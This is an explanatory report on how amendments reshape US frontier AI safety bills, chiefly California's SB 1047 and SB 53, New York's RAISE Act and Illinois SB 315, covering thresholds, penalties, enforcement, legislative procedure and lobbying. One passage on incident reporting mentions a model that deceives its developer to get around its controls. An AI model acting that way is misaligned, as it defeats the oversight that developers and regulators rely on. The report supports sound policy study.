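# How amendments weaken or strengthen frontier AI safety bills in the United States

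## What a frontier-model safety bill contains and how it is amended

A frontier-model safety bill would place duties on companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier models. Lawmakers usually define these models by the amount of computing used to train them, and most US bills set the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bills address rare but very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human directing it. A typical bill requires a company to publish a plan for managing these dangers and to report serious incidents to a public authority.

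California's legislature passed the first prominent frontier-model safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Newsom signed a narrower successor, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, treats the three state laws as versions of one template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. Members of Congress have circulated several draft bills, some of which would displace the state laws.

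Legislators amended all of these bills, often late in the process and often by changing only a number or a verb. The italicized clauses below are invented to show how such edits work. Examples from real bills include the bill's name.

### Coverage, duties and triggers

A bill's duties apply only to companies that meet its definitions. Most bills apply two tests. A company that trains a model above the computing threshold is a frontier developer, and one that also passes a size test is a large frontier developer, with heavier duties. In SB 53 the size test is annual revenue over $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, according to a staff analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). If an amendment raised the figure in the clause *This Act applies to a developer with annual revenue above $200 million* to $800 million, a company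 earning $500 million would no longer have any duties under the bill, even though the wording of the duties had not changed. Counting affiliates' revenue widens coverage, because otherwise a rich parent company could stay under the threshold by training its models in a subsidiary with almost no revenue.

An early version of SB 1047 covered more models. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) records that this version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and to any model likely to match their performance on common benchmarks. The bill would therefore still have covered a developer that used less compute to train an equally capable model.

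A the strength of a bill's duties depends on its verbs. Under *A developer shall publish a safety framework*, the company must publish a written account of how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. If an amendment changes "shall" to "may", publication is optional, as it was before the bill. A less visible amendment shortens *write, publish and follow a safety framework* to *write and publish a safety framework*, which lets a developer depart from its own plan without breaking the law. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but largely lets them decide what the frameworks contain. The committee's staff noted that the bill sets no particular standards and has developers explain whether and how they manage the risks.

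On 17 September 2024, David Evan Harris told a US Senate hearing that lobbyists ask legislators to replace "shall" with "may" in bills. Harris had worked on civic integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023. The hearing page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists him as senior policy adviser at the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, a civil-society group that proposes legislation. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024), he said that "laws with shalls rather than mays are essential", because otherwise the rules become voluntary and many companies delay or do nothing. When Senator Richard Blumenthal asked how technology companies had behaved while Harris worked on bills in California, Harris said that lobbyists, some from named companies and some working through industry groups, had requested this change and at the last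 minute turned well-meant language into "something that is meaningless". He added that groups sponsoring a bold bill are told it will fail unless they weaken it, sometimes over many rounds.

Harris was not neutral, since the practice had affected his own group's bills. His California work concerned deepfakes and elections, and he named no company or clause. His testimony is good evidence that the practice exists, but it only weakly indicates how common it is.

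Some duties apply all the time, while others apply only after a certain event, such as the duty to report a critical safety incident. Legislators can define these incidents by the risk they create or the harm they cause. For example, a bill might say *A developer shall report any theft of model weights that creates a risk of harm*. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Under this clause, the company must report the theft as soon as it discovers it. If an amendment changes *that creates a risk of harm* to *resulting in injury*, the company does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. SB 53 uses the second form for stolen weights, requiring a report only if death or bodily injury results. Its rule on deception is broader. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls if the behavior shows a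 materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits most of the other duties. SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Separate incidents don't count together toward the threshold. If a model helped criminals commit a thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

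### Standard of conduct, verification and deadlines

A bill's wording sets the standard by which a court judges a developer when something goes wrong. If the bill says *a developer shall prevent its model from causing mass casualties*, the outcome decides whether the developer complied. If it says *a developer shall take reasonable care to prevent* them, the ordinary negligence standard applies, so the court asks what a careful developer would have done and hears evidence about rivals' practices. If it says *a developer shall act in good faith to prevent* them, a sincere but careless company complies. The reasonable-care version adds less to existing law than it may seem to, because California's Civil Code already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through want of ordinary care, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of SB 1047 pointed out. A statute can still add to the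 law by specifying what care includes, such as testing before release.

Changing a single conjunction can weaken a bill. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts a statement that was made in good faith *and* was reasonable in the circumstances. If an amendment replaced "and" with "or", a company could lawfully publish an unreasonable assurance as long as its executives believed it.

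Verification clauses determine whether anyone outside the company checks what it reports about itself. The wording *A large developer shall retain an independent auditor every year* requires a third-party audit, an outside check of whether the developer follows its framework or the law. The wording *A large developer shall describe its use of outside auditors* requires only a disclosure, and a developer with no auditor can comply by reporting that it has none. The Illinois law requires audits, while SB 53 only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. An amendment can also weaken an audit clause by letting the company withhold documents from the auditor or by limiting the auditor to confirming that a framework exists.

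Amendments can change both the length of a reporting deadline and the event that starts it. The spring 2024 text of SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. SB 53 allows 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's final law kept a 72-hour rule, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Changing *within 72 hours of discovering an incident* to *within 72 hours of confirming an incident* can give a company much more time. If it investigates for five weeks before confirming the incident, it has five weeks and three days to report. A reasonable argument for longer periods is that a report filed on the third day may contain little beyond the fact that something happened.

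A later start date can also delay a duty without changing it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless legislators renew it.

### Penalties and the chance of detection

Bills cap penalties at either a dollar amount or a percentage of another figure. The spring 2024 version of SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. Illinois settled on maximums of $1 million and $3 million. For a hypothetical model that cost $400 million to develop, excluding labor, the 10 percent limit would be $40 million. A percentage limit rises as models become more expensive, while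 a dollar limit does not. If a bill sets a maximum of $1 million for each violation, a developer that misses several reports in a year can owe more than $1 million, which a maximum of $1 million for each calendar year would prevent.

What a developer stands to lose also depends on whether anyone finds out. Economists combine the two in an expected penalty:

expected penalty = probability of detection × size of the fine

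Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bill sets a maximum fine of $10 million and requires audits that give the state a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. The expected penalty is 0.5 × $10 million, or $5 million. Amendments then reduce the fine to $1 million and delete the audits, which lowers the chance of detection to 5 percent. The expected penalty falls to 0.05 × $1 million, or $50,000.

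Together, the two amendments cut the expected penalty by a factor of 100. Either one alone would have cut it by a factor of ten, to $500,000. To remove the audits and keep the original deterrent, legislators would have had to raise the fine to $100 million. If meeting the duty costs $2 million a year, a company that considered only money would comply with the original bill but not with a version containing either or both amendments.

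Real companies also consider that a violation can bring bad publicity, lost customers and private lawsuits, and that a court may impose less than the maximum fine. For a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue, even a $5 million fine is less than 1 percent of a year's revenue. Bad publicity may therefore deter more than the fine does, though it also depends on the violation being detected.

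### Who can sue, and what happens to other laws

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Illinois law. The alternative is a private right of action, which lets an injured person sue under the statute. An amendment can remove this right from the clause *The Attorney General, or any person injured by a violation, may bring an action* just by striking the words between the commas. Enforcement then depends on the budget and priorities of one public office. Business groups often prioritize this change, in AI bills and others. KALW's *'Suspense files' on chopping block in Sacramento* (2026) reported that business groups were campaigning against a California bill on monopolistic conduct, and that a committee removed its private right of action in August 2026 before letting it proceed.

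Pre-harm enforcement is a government's power to sue, fine or stop a developer before any harm has occurred. The wording *the Attorney General may sue for any violation* includes this power, and adding *that has caused injury* removes it. A bill can also limit the power without removing it. Under SB 1047's spring 2024 text, a court could order a full shutdown of a model, the bill's most drastic remedy, only in response to harm or to an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

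The final sections of a bill usually set out how it interacts with other laws. SB 1047 had a clause that preserved existing rights and remedies under other law. Under such a clause, a person who has no right to sue under the statute can still bring an ordinary negligence claim. A liability shield removes that claim if the developer meets stated conditions, as in *A developer that has published a safety framework is not liable for harm caused by its model*. Replacing "published" with "followed" makes the shield much harder to qualify for.

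Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. The Illinois statute preempts cities and counties, and a federal statute could preempt the states. How much a statute preempts depends on its wording. The clause *No state may enforce a law that conflicts with this Act* would leave a stricter state rule in force if a company could obey both laws. The clause *No state may enforce a law relating to artificial intelligence models* would override that rule, even if Congress had enacted nothing to replace it.

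### California's committees and the end-of-session rush

The legislator who introduces a California bill is its author. Capitol Weekly's *Types of bill amendments in the California Legislature* distinguishes three formal ways to amend it. Author's amendments go through the chair of the committee that has the bill and need no hearing. Committee amendments pass by a roll-call vote and may be "hostile", meaning the author opposes them. Any member can propose a floor amendment, which a majority can adopt. Substantive floor amendments must reach the clerk's desk by the end of the previous business day. A "gut and amend" replaces a bill's entire contents. If the second chamber changes a bill, the first must approve the changes, which the California State Assembly's *Glossary* defines as concurrence.

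Most of the bargaining comes before any of these votes. KQED's *Tensions Rise as California Legislators Keep Bill Negotiations Behind Closed Doors* reported that in 2024 a committee chair, Senator Dave Min, told Assemblymember David Alvarez that senators do not negotiate amendments in open hearings. Alvarez objected to changes in his housing bill, failed to reverse them and withdrew it. Bill authors often receive committee amendments as an ultimatum. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, told a committee in 2023 that for about four and a half years he had always reached a full agreement with the chair before entering a hearing. He usually arrived and said, "I accept the committee's amendments." Min defended the custom by saying that legislators need time to read new language and consult the people it affects.

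A bill's cost can also lead to amendments. In California, any bill estimated to cost $50,000 or more goes onto an appropriations committee's suspense file, and the committee later decides hundreds of bills in one sitting (CalMatters, 2025). In the summer of 2024, the two chambers' committees killed about a third of 830 bills and amended others. Safety bills that create a new state office or give an agency reports to review are vulnerable at this stage. Harris told the Senate that the state's budget deficit had made it very hard to pass anything with a significant cost.

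California's Proposition 54, which voters passed in 2016, requires a bill's final text to be online for 72 hours before the vote (League of Women Voters of California, *Proposition 54*, 2016). Micheli (2025), in *How Is a Bill 'In Print' When It Will Be Amended*, noted that, as a result, the legislature's website can show a bill as published two days before the date of its amendment. The rule makes last-minute deals public about three days before the vote, which is still very little time to review a rewrite of a technical bill. SB 53's late edits are dated 5 September 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee took up the new text on 11 September. Legislators also have many other bills to read. The Senate Judiciary Committee heard 64 bills in a single hearing in 2024, and on the last night of that session Assembly leaders limited each speaker to 30 seconds.

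### New York's second negotiation

New York's legislature passes most of its bills by June. Governor Hochul then has until the end of the year to act on them, because legislative leaders customarily wait for her office to request each one, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). This produces a second round of bargaining, in which she can sign a bill, veto it, or sign it on condition of a chapter amendment, a second bill that changes the law she has just approved.

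Bragg and Mellins (2024), in *How the Governor Upends Bills Before Signing Them*, found that New York Governor Kathy Hochul had amended roughly one in seven of the bills sent to her, twice her predecessor's rate. All 213 legislators vote on a bill in June, but the changes made in December are negotiated by the governor, the legislative leaders, the bill's sponsors and their staffs. Sponsors have good reason to accept the governor's changes, because refusing risks a veto, and Democrats had never overridden one despite holding veto-proof majorities for three legislative sessions. Senator Brad Hoylman-Sigal said that most of his colleagues think a bill is probably dead if there is no deal by Christmas.

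The agreement is not legally binding, according to *Everything You Ever Wanted to Know About “Chapter Amendments”* (2023), a guide by the government-reform group Reinvent Albany. The original law stands until the legislature passes the second bill, usually between January and March. Some changes are modest, such as one in 2022 that raised the threshold for the state comptroller's advance review of contracts from $85,000 to $125,000. Others defeat a bill's main purpose. The LLC Transparency Act, as the legislature passed it, would have created a public database of company owners. After a real estate lobbying group objected, Hochul's office obtained a version that lets only law enforcement and regulators consult the database.

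In December 2025 Hochul was negotiating many such deals at once, and WAMC's *New rules for NY prisons, artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that she cleared more than 100 bills before the new year. One was the RAISE Act. According to City & State New York (2025), her opening proposal for it was almost a copy of SB 53.

### Illinois and its numbered amendments

Illinois legislators can amend a bill in committee or on the floor of either chamber. According to the Illinois Legislative Research Unit's *How A Bill Becomes Law in Illinois* (2016), the House Rules Committee or the Senate Committee on Assignments must approve a committee or floor amendment before members can consider it. The governor can also use an amendatory veto to return a bill with a list of proposed changes. If both chambers accept the changes, the altered bill becomes law. Legislators vote on these changes before the law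 takes effect, unlike those in a New York chapter amendment.

SB 315 shows how quickly a chamber can amend and pass a bill. Illinois requires each chamber to read a bill by title on three different days, according to 50 Constitutions. SB 315 began in January 2025 under the title "BUSINESS-TECH" and had its first two Senate readings that winter, more than a year before it became an AI safety bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists four floor amendments by Senator Mary Edly-Allen in May 2026. A Senate committee endorsed the first two by 13 votes to none. The third and fourth went to the floor without that step, and Edly-Allen filed the fourth on 21 May, the same day that the Senate adopted all four and passed the bill by 52 to 5. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* opens by "replacing everything after the enacting clause", which is the Illinois form of a gut and amend.

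### Drafts, markups and riders in Congress

A federal bill often starts as a discussion draft, which a member or committee circulates for comment before introduction. The writers can change any line of the draft without a vote. After introduction, a committee may hold a markup, a meeting where members propose amendments, vote on them and decide whether to send the bill to the full chamber.

Committee approval is seldom enough for a bill to become law. The Senate Commerce Committee advanced ten AI bills on 31 July 2024, just before the August recess, but Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills*, gave the bills a very slim chance of passing that election year. The House science committee advanced nine more in September, according to Tech Policy Press' *September 2024 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2024).

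Few bills get floor time, so members of Congress try to attach their proposals as riders, which are provisions added to a bill on another subject. They prefer a bill that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defense authorization or a measure that keeps the government funded. Leaders can add a rider during closed negotiations over the final text. Unless leaders allow a separate vote on the rider, a member can vote against it only by voting against the whole bill.

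### Who asked for the change

The public can often find out which officeholder put a change into a bill, but none of these procedures requires anyone to disclose who outside government asked for it.

| Change | Officeholder on record | Trace of outside requests |
|---|---|---|
| California author's or committee amendment | Author or committee, with a dated text | Letters to committees |
| California suspense-file amendment | Committee, sometimes in one line | Letters to committees |
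| New York chapter amendment | Governor and bill sponsors | General reasons in the governor's memo |
| Illinois floor amendment | Named sponsor and filing date | Witness slips |
| Markup amendment in Congress | Member who offers it | Lobbying reports |
| Discussion draft | Office that releases it | Comments, if their writers publish them |
| Rider | Often no single member | Lobbying reports |

California's gap is the best documented. After SB 53 passed, reporters at the San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's office who had sought its late changes, and a spokesperson declined to answer. When the reporters requested legislative records, the Senate Rules Committee released letters that companies and organizations had sent to committees. It released no direct communications with Wiener or his staff, citing a legal exemption that allows but does not require withholding. The Assembly privacy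 committee's analysis lists thirteen ways the bill had been narrowed and attributes them collectively to "opposition concerns". It names the opponents elsewhere but doesn't link any of them to a specific change. Suspense-file results can give even less detail. In the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2025), the entry for one cannabis bill reports amendments "related to hemp flower" and some technical ones.

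New York's governor gives her reasons in her own terms in memos. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her message on the RAISE Act, in which she faulted the bill for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Reinvent Albany warns that such memos sometimes leave out specifics, so the exact wording may appear only when legislators introduce the second bill.

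Illinois offers somewhat more information. According to the ACLU of Illinois' *Illinois State Legislature FAQ*, anyone who wants to state a position at a committee hearing must file a witness slip. The House also keeps audio recordings of its committees, though the Senate makes none available. A slip shows that a company supported or opposed a bill, but not that it drafted a clause.

Federal lobbying reports have the same limit on a larger scale. In *Generative Influence*, Tanglis and O'Grady counted more than a quarter of federal lobbyists as working on AI issues. Lobbyists' filings identify the client, the issues and often the bill number, but they do not have to disclose which sentence the client wanted changed.

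## California's SB 1047 in 2024: liability and enforcement are narrowed before a veto

Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Legislators amended the bill ten times before the final votes, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* dates the last two versions 19 and 22 August. Several earlier amendments made the bill stricter, but the August ones sharply reduced the state's power to punish a developer that had broken the law without yet causing harm.

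### The February text

The introduced bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), used the term "covered model" for a frontier model. Before training one, a developer had to decide whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A capability was hazardous if it made certain disasters significantly easier to cause, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or a model acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. Developers also had to count capabilities that emerged only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data).

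A developer that could rule out the danger certified this under penalty of perjury and escaped most of the other duties. Any other developer had to protect the model's weights from well-resourced attackers and be able to shut the model down promptly. It also had to write and follow a safety framework, which SB 1047 called a "safety and security protocol". The framework had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a hazardous model, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm. It also had to describe the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. The developer could not train or release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. A senior officer had to certify compliance every year. The bill mentioned audits only briefly, requiring developers to conduct them "including through third parties as appropriate".

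Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident, defined broadly enough to include any theft of a covered model's weights, whether or not the theft made a disaster more likely. The reports and certifications would go to a new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The division would also issue safety standards, accredit auditors and charge fees. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have to identify any customer buying enough computing to train a covered model. These companies and the developers would also have to publish uniform prices, a rule with little connection to catastrophic risk.

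The bill stated that the attorney general "shall" sue if he had reasonable cause to believe someone was violating the law. A court could impose the penalties of up to 10 and 30 percent of development costs whether or not the violation had harmed anyone. It could issue injunctions, including orders to delete a model, only if there was harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

### Cost thresholds, open models and fine-tuning

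The Senate passed the bill by 32 to 1 in May. On 5 June, in the Assembly, Wiener removed the part of the definition that covered models of similar performance and added a cost test in its place. As amended that day, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The cost test kept startups and universities out of the bill, but it would also shrink the bill's coverage as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and prices then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without owing any duties.

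The same amendments lowered the base for penalties from the cost of developing the model, excluding labor, to the market price of the computing used to train it. They also barred penalties for violations before 2026. Developers now had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability, rather than "exclude the possibility" of one. Under a new definition, reasonable assurance did not mean full or practical certainty.

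Another change that spring resembles the "shall" to "may" edits that David Evan Harris described to the US Senate. In the February version, a developer "shall determine" whether its model was safe enough for reduced duties. In the June version, it "may determine" whether the model qualified for what was now called a limited duty exemption. This edit weakened the bill very little, because a developer that skipped the determination had to meet all the duties.

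The Assembly's privacy committee then abolished the exemption. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained of a catch-22, in which a developer had to test a model to claim the exemption but had to claim it before training, when there was nothing to test. The complaint was partly right. The early exemption did require companies to certify the safety of a model that did not yet exist, but a developer could still train a model without the exemption by meeting the full duties. The committee's staff also saw no reason to fully exempt some models from a bill about the risks of very large ones. The committee's June 2024 amendments required every developer of a covered model to write a framework and assess the model's risks.

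The committee closed several other loopholes as well:

- The bill had excluded computing clusters from its definition of a developer. Staff asked whether OpenAI could escape the law by buying a cluster and training its next model there.
- It had exempted "derivative" models from most duties and had counted an unmodified copy as a derivative. A company could have trained a model, copied it to other machines and released the copy.
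- It had told developers to "refrain from" releasing a dangerous model, which arguably required only that they try. The new text prohibited the release.
- It had made accreditation optional for auditors. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model.

Developers of open models, who publish their models' weights for anyone to download, feared that the shutdown rule would force them to build in a kill switch. The February text defined a full shutdown as stopping "all copies and derivative models" on all computers within the control of "a person", without specifying which person. The June text specified the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It also added an exception for certain licenses, but the Chamber of Commerce called the exception unnecessarily difficult to interpret. The privacy committee limited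 the rule on derivatives to those the developer controlled, and the final bill applied the same limit to the covered model itself. A company that had published its weights would therefore need to be able to stop only the copies on its own machines.

Amendments also defined when responsibility for a model passed to another company that fine-tuned it. On 5 June Wiener set the threshold at 25 percent of the computing used for the original training. Below that threshold, the modified model was still a derivative of the original, and the first developer had to guard against its misuse. The privacy committee replaced the percentage with a fixed amount, 3 × 10^25 operations. This is 30 percent of the original computing for a model trained with 10^26 operations but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27, so responsibility for the larger model would pass to the second company much sooner than under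 the 25 percent rule.

Committee staff doubted that the first developer could guarantee a model's safety against so much further training. They cited OpenAI's statement that its models begin to behave differently after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short chunks of text). According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. The staff had no better number, so the committee let the Frontier Model Division revise both computing thresholds starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost test. At the time, the bill would have covered no existing model, because the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of the required computing.

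### The August amendments

Wiener agreed to the largest set of changes on 15 August, as the bill left the Assembly Appropriations Committee. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists them with a reason for each. Nathan Calvin, who wrote it, was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, so the summary is sympathetic to the bill, but most of it matches the legislative text.

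Amendments to SB 1047 replaced its "reasonable assurance" standard with one of "reasonable care". The old standard depended on how confident a developer could be about the result. Suppose that a company ran every known test and still could not tell whether its model would help someone make a pathogen. It would fail the old standard because it could not honestly give an assurance, but it could meet the new one because a court would judge its conduct. The bill's final text listed four factors for courts to weigh: the quality of the developer's framework, how faithfully the developer followed it, how the framework compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer investigated and managed its risks. These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a developer could not escape liability merely by matching careless rivals.

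The bill still banned releasing dangerous models, and developers could not defend themselves by showing they had taken care, but the wording of the ban changed. The successive official digests in CalMatters' *SB 1047* show that in July the ban applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can cause or enable" a critical harm, and that in August this became "will cause or materially enable". Under the August wording, the state had to show that the harm was likely enough to make the risk unreasonable, as well as that the model was capable of causing or enabling it.

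An amendment replaced certifications under penalty of perjury with "statements of compliance" that developers would submit to the attorney general. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an honest mistake had never been a crime under the bill. But the possibility of prosecution still frightened developers, who would be signing predictions about an uncertain technology. Calvin noted that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency would continue to apply.

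The amendments removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have worked only on frontier models, along with its power to charge fees. They gave its three main tasks to the existing Government Operations Agency: updating the computing thresholds, issuing safety guidance and regulating auditors. A supervisory board, which the privacy committee had created with five members, grew to nine and had to approve the agency's regulations.

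Related changes made the bill stricter. Developers would originally have sent their frameworks and audit reports to the division. Under the amended bill, they had to publish these documents, with redactions for public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the attorney general the full versions on request. The agency's rules for auditors would be binding, whereas the division would have issued only guidance. The first annual audits moved up from 2028 to 2026, although developers no longer needed an auditor's certificate before release.

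The amendments to SB 1047 let the attorney general seek a civil penalty only if a developer's violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The February version had allowed fines without harm but restricted injunctions with a condition that the final text dropped.

Suppose that in 2026 a company spent $200 million on computing to train a covered model and never wrote a safety framework, but nothing went wrong. Under the June text, a court could have fined the company up to $20 million for a first violation. Under the final text, a court could not have fined it, but the attorney general could have asked a court to order the company to write the framework.

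It is less certain that a judge would agree. Calvin pointed out that California law reserves injunctions for wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, and a missing document might not meet that test. *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that supported the bill, gave more promising cases, such as ordering a developer to fix an egregious vulnerability or to reduce an unreasonable risk before it continued selling a model. Amendments also removed deletion and full shutdown from the bill's list of remedies, but a court could still order any other relief it considered appropriate.

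The harm condition did not apply to cluster operators or auditors. Operators that broke the customer-identification rules could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and up to $10 million for a related series, even if no harm occurred. The same limits applied to auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings, so an auditor could be fined for a false report about a developer's missing framework even when the developer itself owed no fine.

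Under the amendments, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would become a developer only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on them. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 cost $30 million, so the new threshold exempted no one the old one had covered. It would protect companies if computing became cheaper or the agency lowered the number of operations, because the agency had no power to lower the dollar figure. Calvin presented this permanence as the amendment's main benefit for open-source developers. The amendments also clarified that only fine-tuning done by the company itself counted, not training that others had already added to a downloaded model.

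The final text added the same $10 million minimum to its definition of a fine-tuned derivative. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for less than $10 million was neither a new covered model nor a derivative of the old one. This was probably a drafting mistake, and the original developer's framework still had to address the risks of later modification. But a developer could have argued that it had no duty to guard against the misuse of cheaply altered copies, which are the easiest to make.

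Smaller amendments dealt with causation, test records and pricing. A harm counted only if the model caused or "materially enabled" it. The privacy committee had exempted harm from information publicly accessible elsewhere. The August text narrowed this exemption to information an ordinary person could reasonably find, so harm from a weapon recipe that a model assembled from obscure virology papers would not be exempt. Earlier texts had made developers specify their tests before training, but the amendments let them record the specific tests later, before deployment. The amendments also removed the uniform-pricing rule.

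### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would have had duties under the bill. On 23 July it sent the Appropriations Committee a letter headed "support if amended". Anthropic (2024) endorsed the bill's "safety core", meaning that frontier companies should have safety frameworks, be honest about them and have an incentive to make them work. It objected to the state enforcing the contents of those frameworks. Its own framework was less than a year old, and applying it to a first product launch had uncovered many ambiguities. It also argued that regulators with no experience of building such models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe.

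Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Companies would choose their own safety measures, and a company whose poor safety framework contributed to a catastrophe would share liability for the harm. Anthropic promised to support the bill only if the legislature made all the changes it requested.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented frameworks, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Fines on developers require harm or imminent risk; injunctions can cover every duty |
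| Make the quality of the framework a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division and let the Government Operations Agency only raise the thresholds | Division abolished; agency can revise computing thresholds, issue guidance and regulate auditors |
| Remove references to perjury | Adopted |
| Publish redacted frameworks | Adopted |
| Remove uniform pricing | Adopted |
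| Remove customer checks by cloud providers | Rejected |
| Set the fine-tuning threshold at $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever is greater | $10 million, plus 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Limit whistleblower protection to framework violations and false statements by direct employees | Mostly rejected; lighter duties for contractors |
| Extend the incident deadline from 72 hours to 15 days | Rejected |

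The legislature limited fines more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's proposal would have let the state act before any harm occurred if a company failed to publish or implement a framework, or made materially false statements about one.

The rejected request on incident reports matters less than it appears to, because developers would have had fewer incidents to report. The deadline stayed at 72 hours, but since June the definition had covered only incidents that "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm.

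In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) described the new bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It believed that the benefits now "likely outweigh" the costs but said that it was not certain. It still worried that pre-harm enforcement might return through the bill's auditing requirements. Auditors had to check compliance with every requirement, including the duty of reasonable care, and the Government Operations Agency would write the auditors' rules, so the agency could influence what counted as reasonable care before any court had considered the question. Anthropic also thought that the attorney general's power to seek injunctions could allow overreach, though much less than the original powers.

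In August 2024, Anthropic told Newsom that SB 1047 left the details of each company's framework up to the company. But when it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it criticized "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". The 2024 description fits the final text better, although the bill did prescribe some of a framework's contents, such as testing procedures and the conditions for a shutdown.

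### Whether the bill still had force

People who wanted a strong law had good reason to dislike the August amendments, which removed the fine for skipping frameworks, tests and audits. These measures are useful because they come before a disaster. A reader of Anthropic's July letter raised this worry in the forum comment *What’s the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, calling the proposed shift to deterrence "particularly concerning".

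Penalties imposed after harm occurs are a poor substitute for preventing it. If a model trained with $100 million of computing caused $500 million of damage, the civil penalty for a first violation could not exceed $10 million. Damages in a lawsuit could be far higher, but an attack with mass casualties could cost more than even a rich developer could pay. Because other people would bear most of the losses, the developer's owners would have less reason to be careful than if they had to cover the full harm.

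Calvin and Wiener argued that the amendments removed only mistakes and kept the bill's purpose. In his office's press release on the final vote, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, Wiener still called the bill a "light touch, commonsense measure." The final text supports much of their argument. Developers still had to write, follow and publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. They also still needed a way to shut down the models they controlled and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Some of the deleted provisions were defects, including the requirements to charge uniform prices and to specify every test before a training run that might last months.

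The amendments therefore weakened the penalties for ignoring the duties much more than the duties themselves. For a company like Anthropic, which already had a framework and cared about its reputation, the final bill would have worked much like the July version. The changes would have mattered more for a company that preferred to publish nothing and risk enforcement. The attorney general's only strong tool against such a company was an injunction, and no court had tested whether a missing framework was enough to justify one. An amendment restoring a modest fine for failing to publish or follow a framework would have fixed this, and Anthropic's July proposal had left room for one.

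Other opponents objected to liability itself, so no change to the care standard could have satisfied them. The Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, because a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken the country's technological lead. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that they appreciated the added flexibility and clarity but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill".

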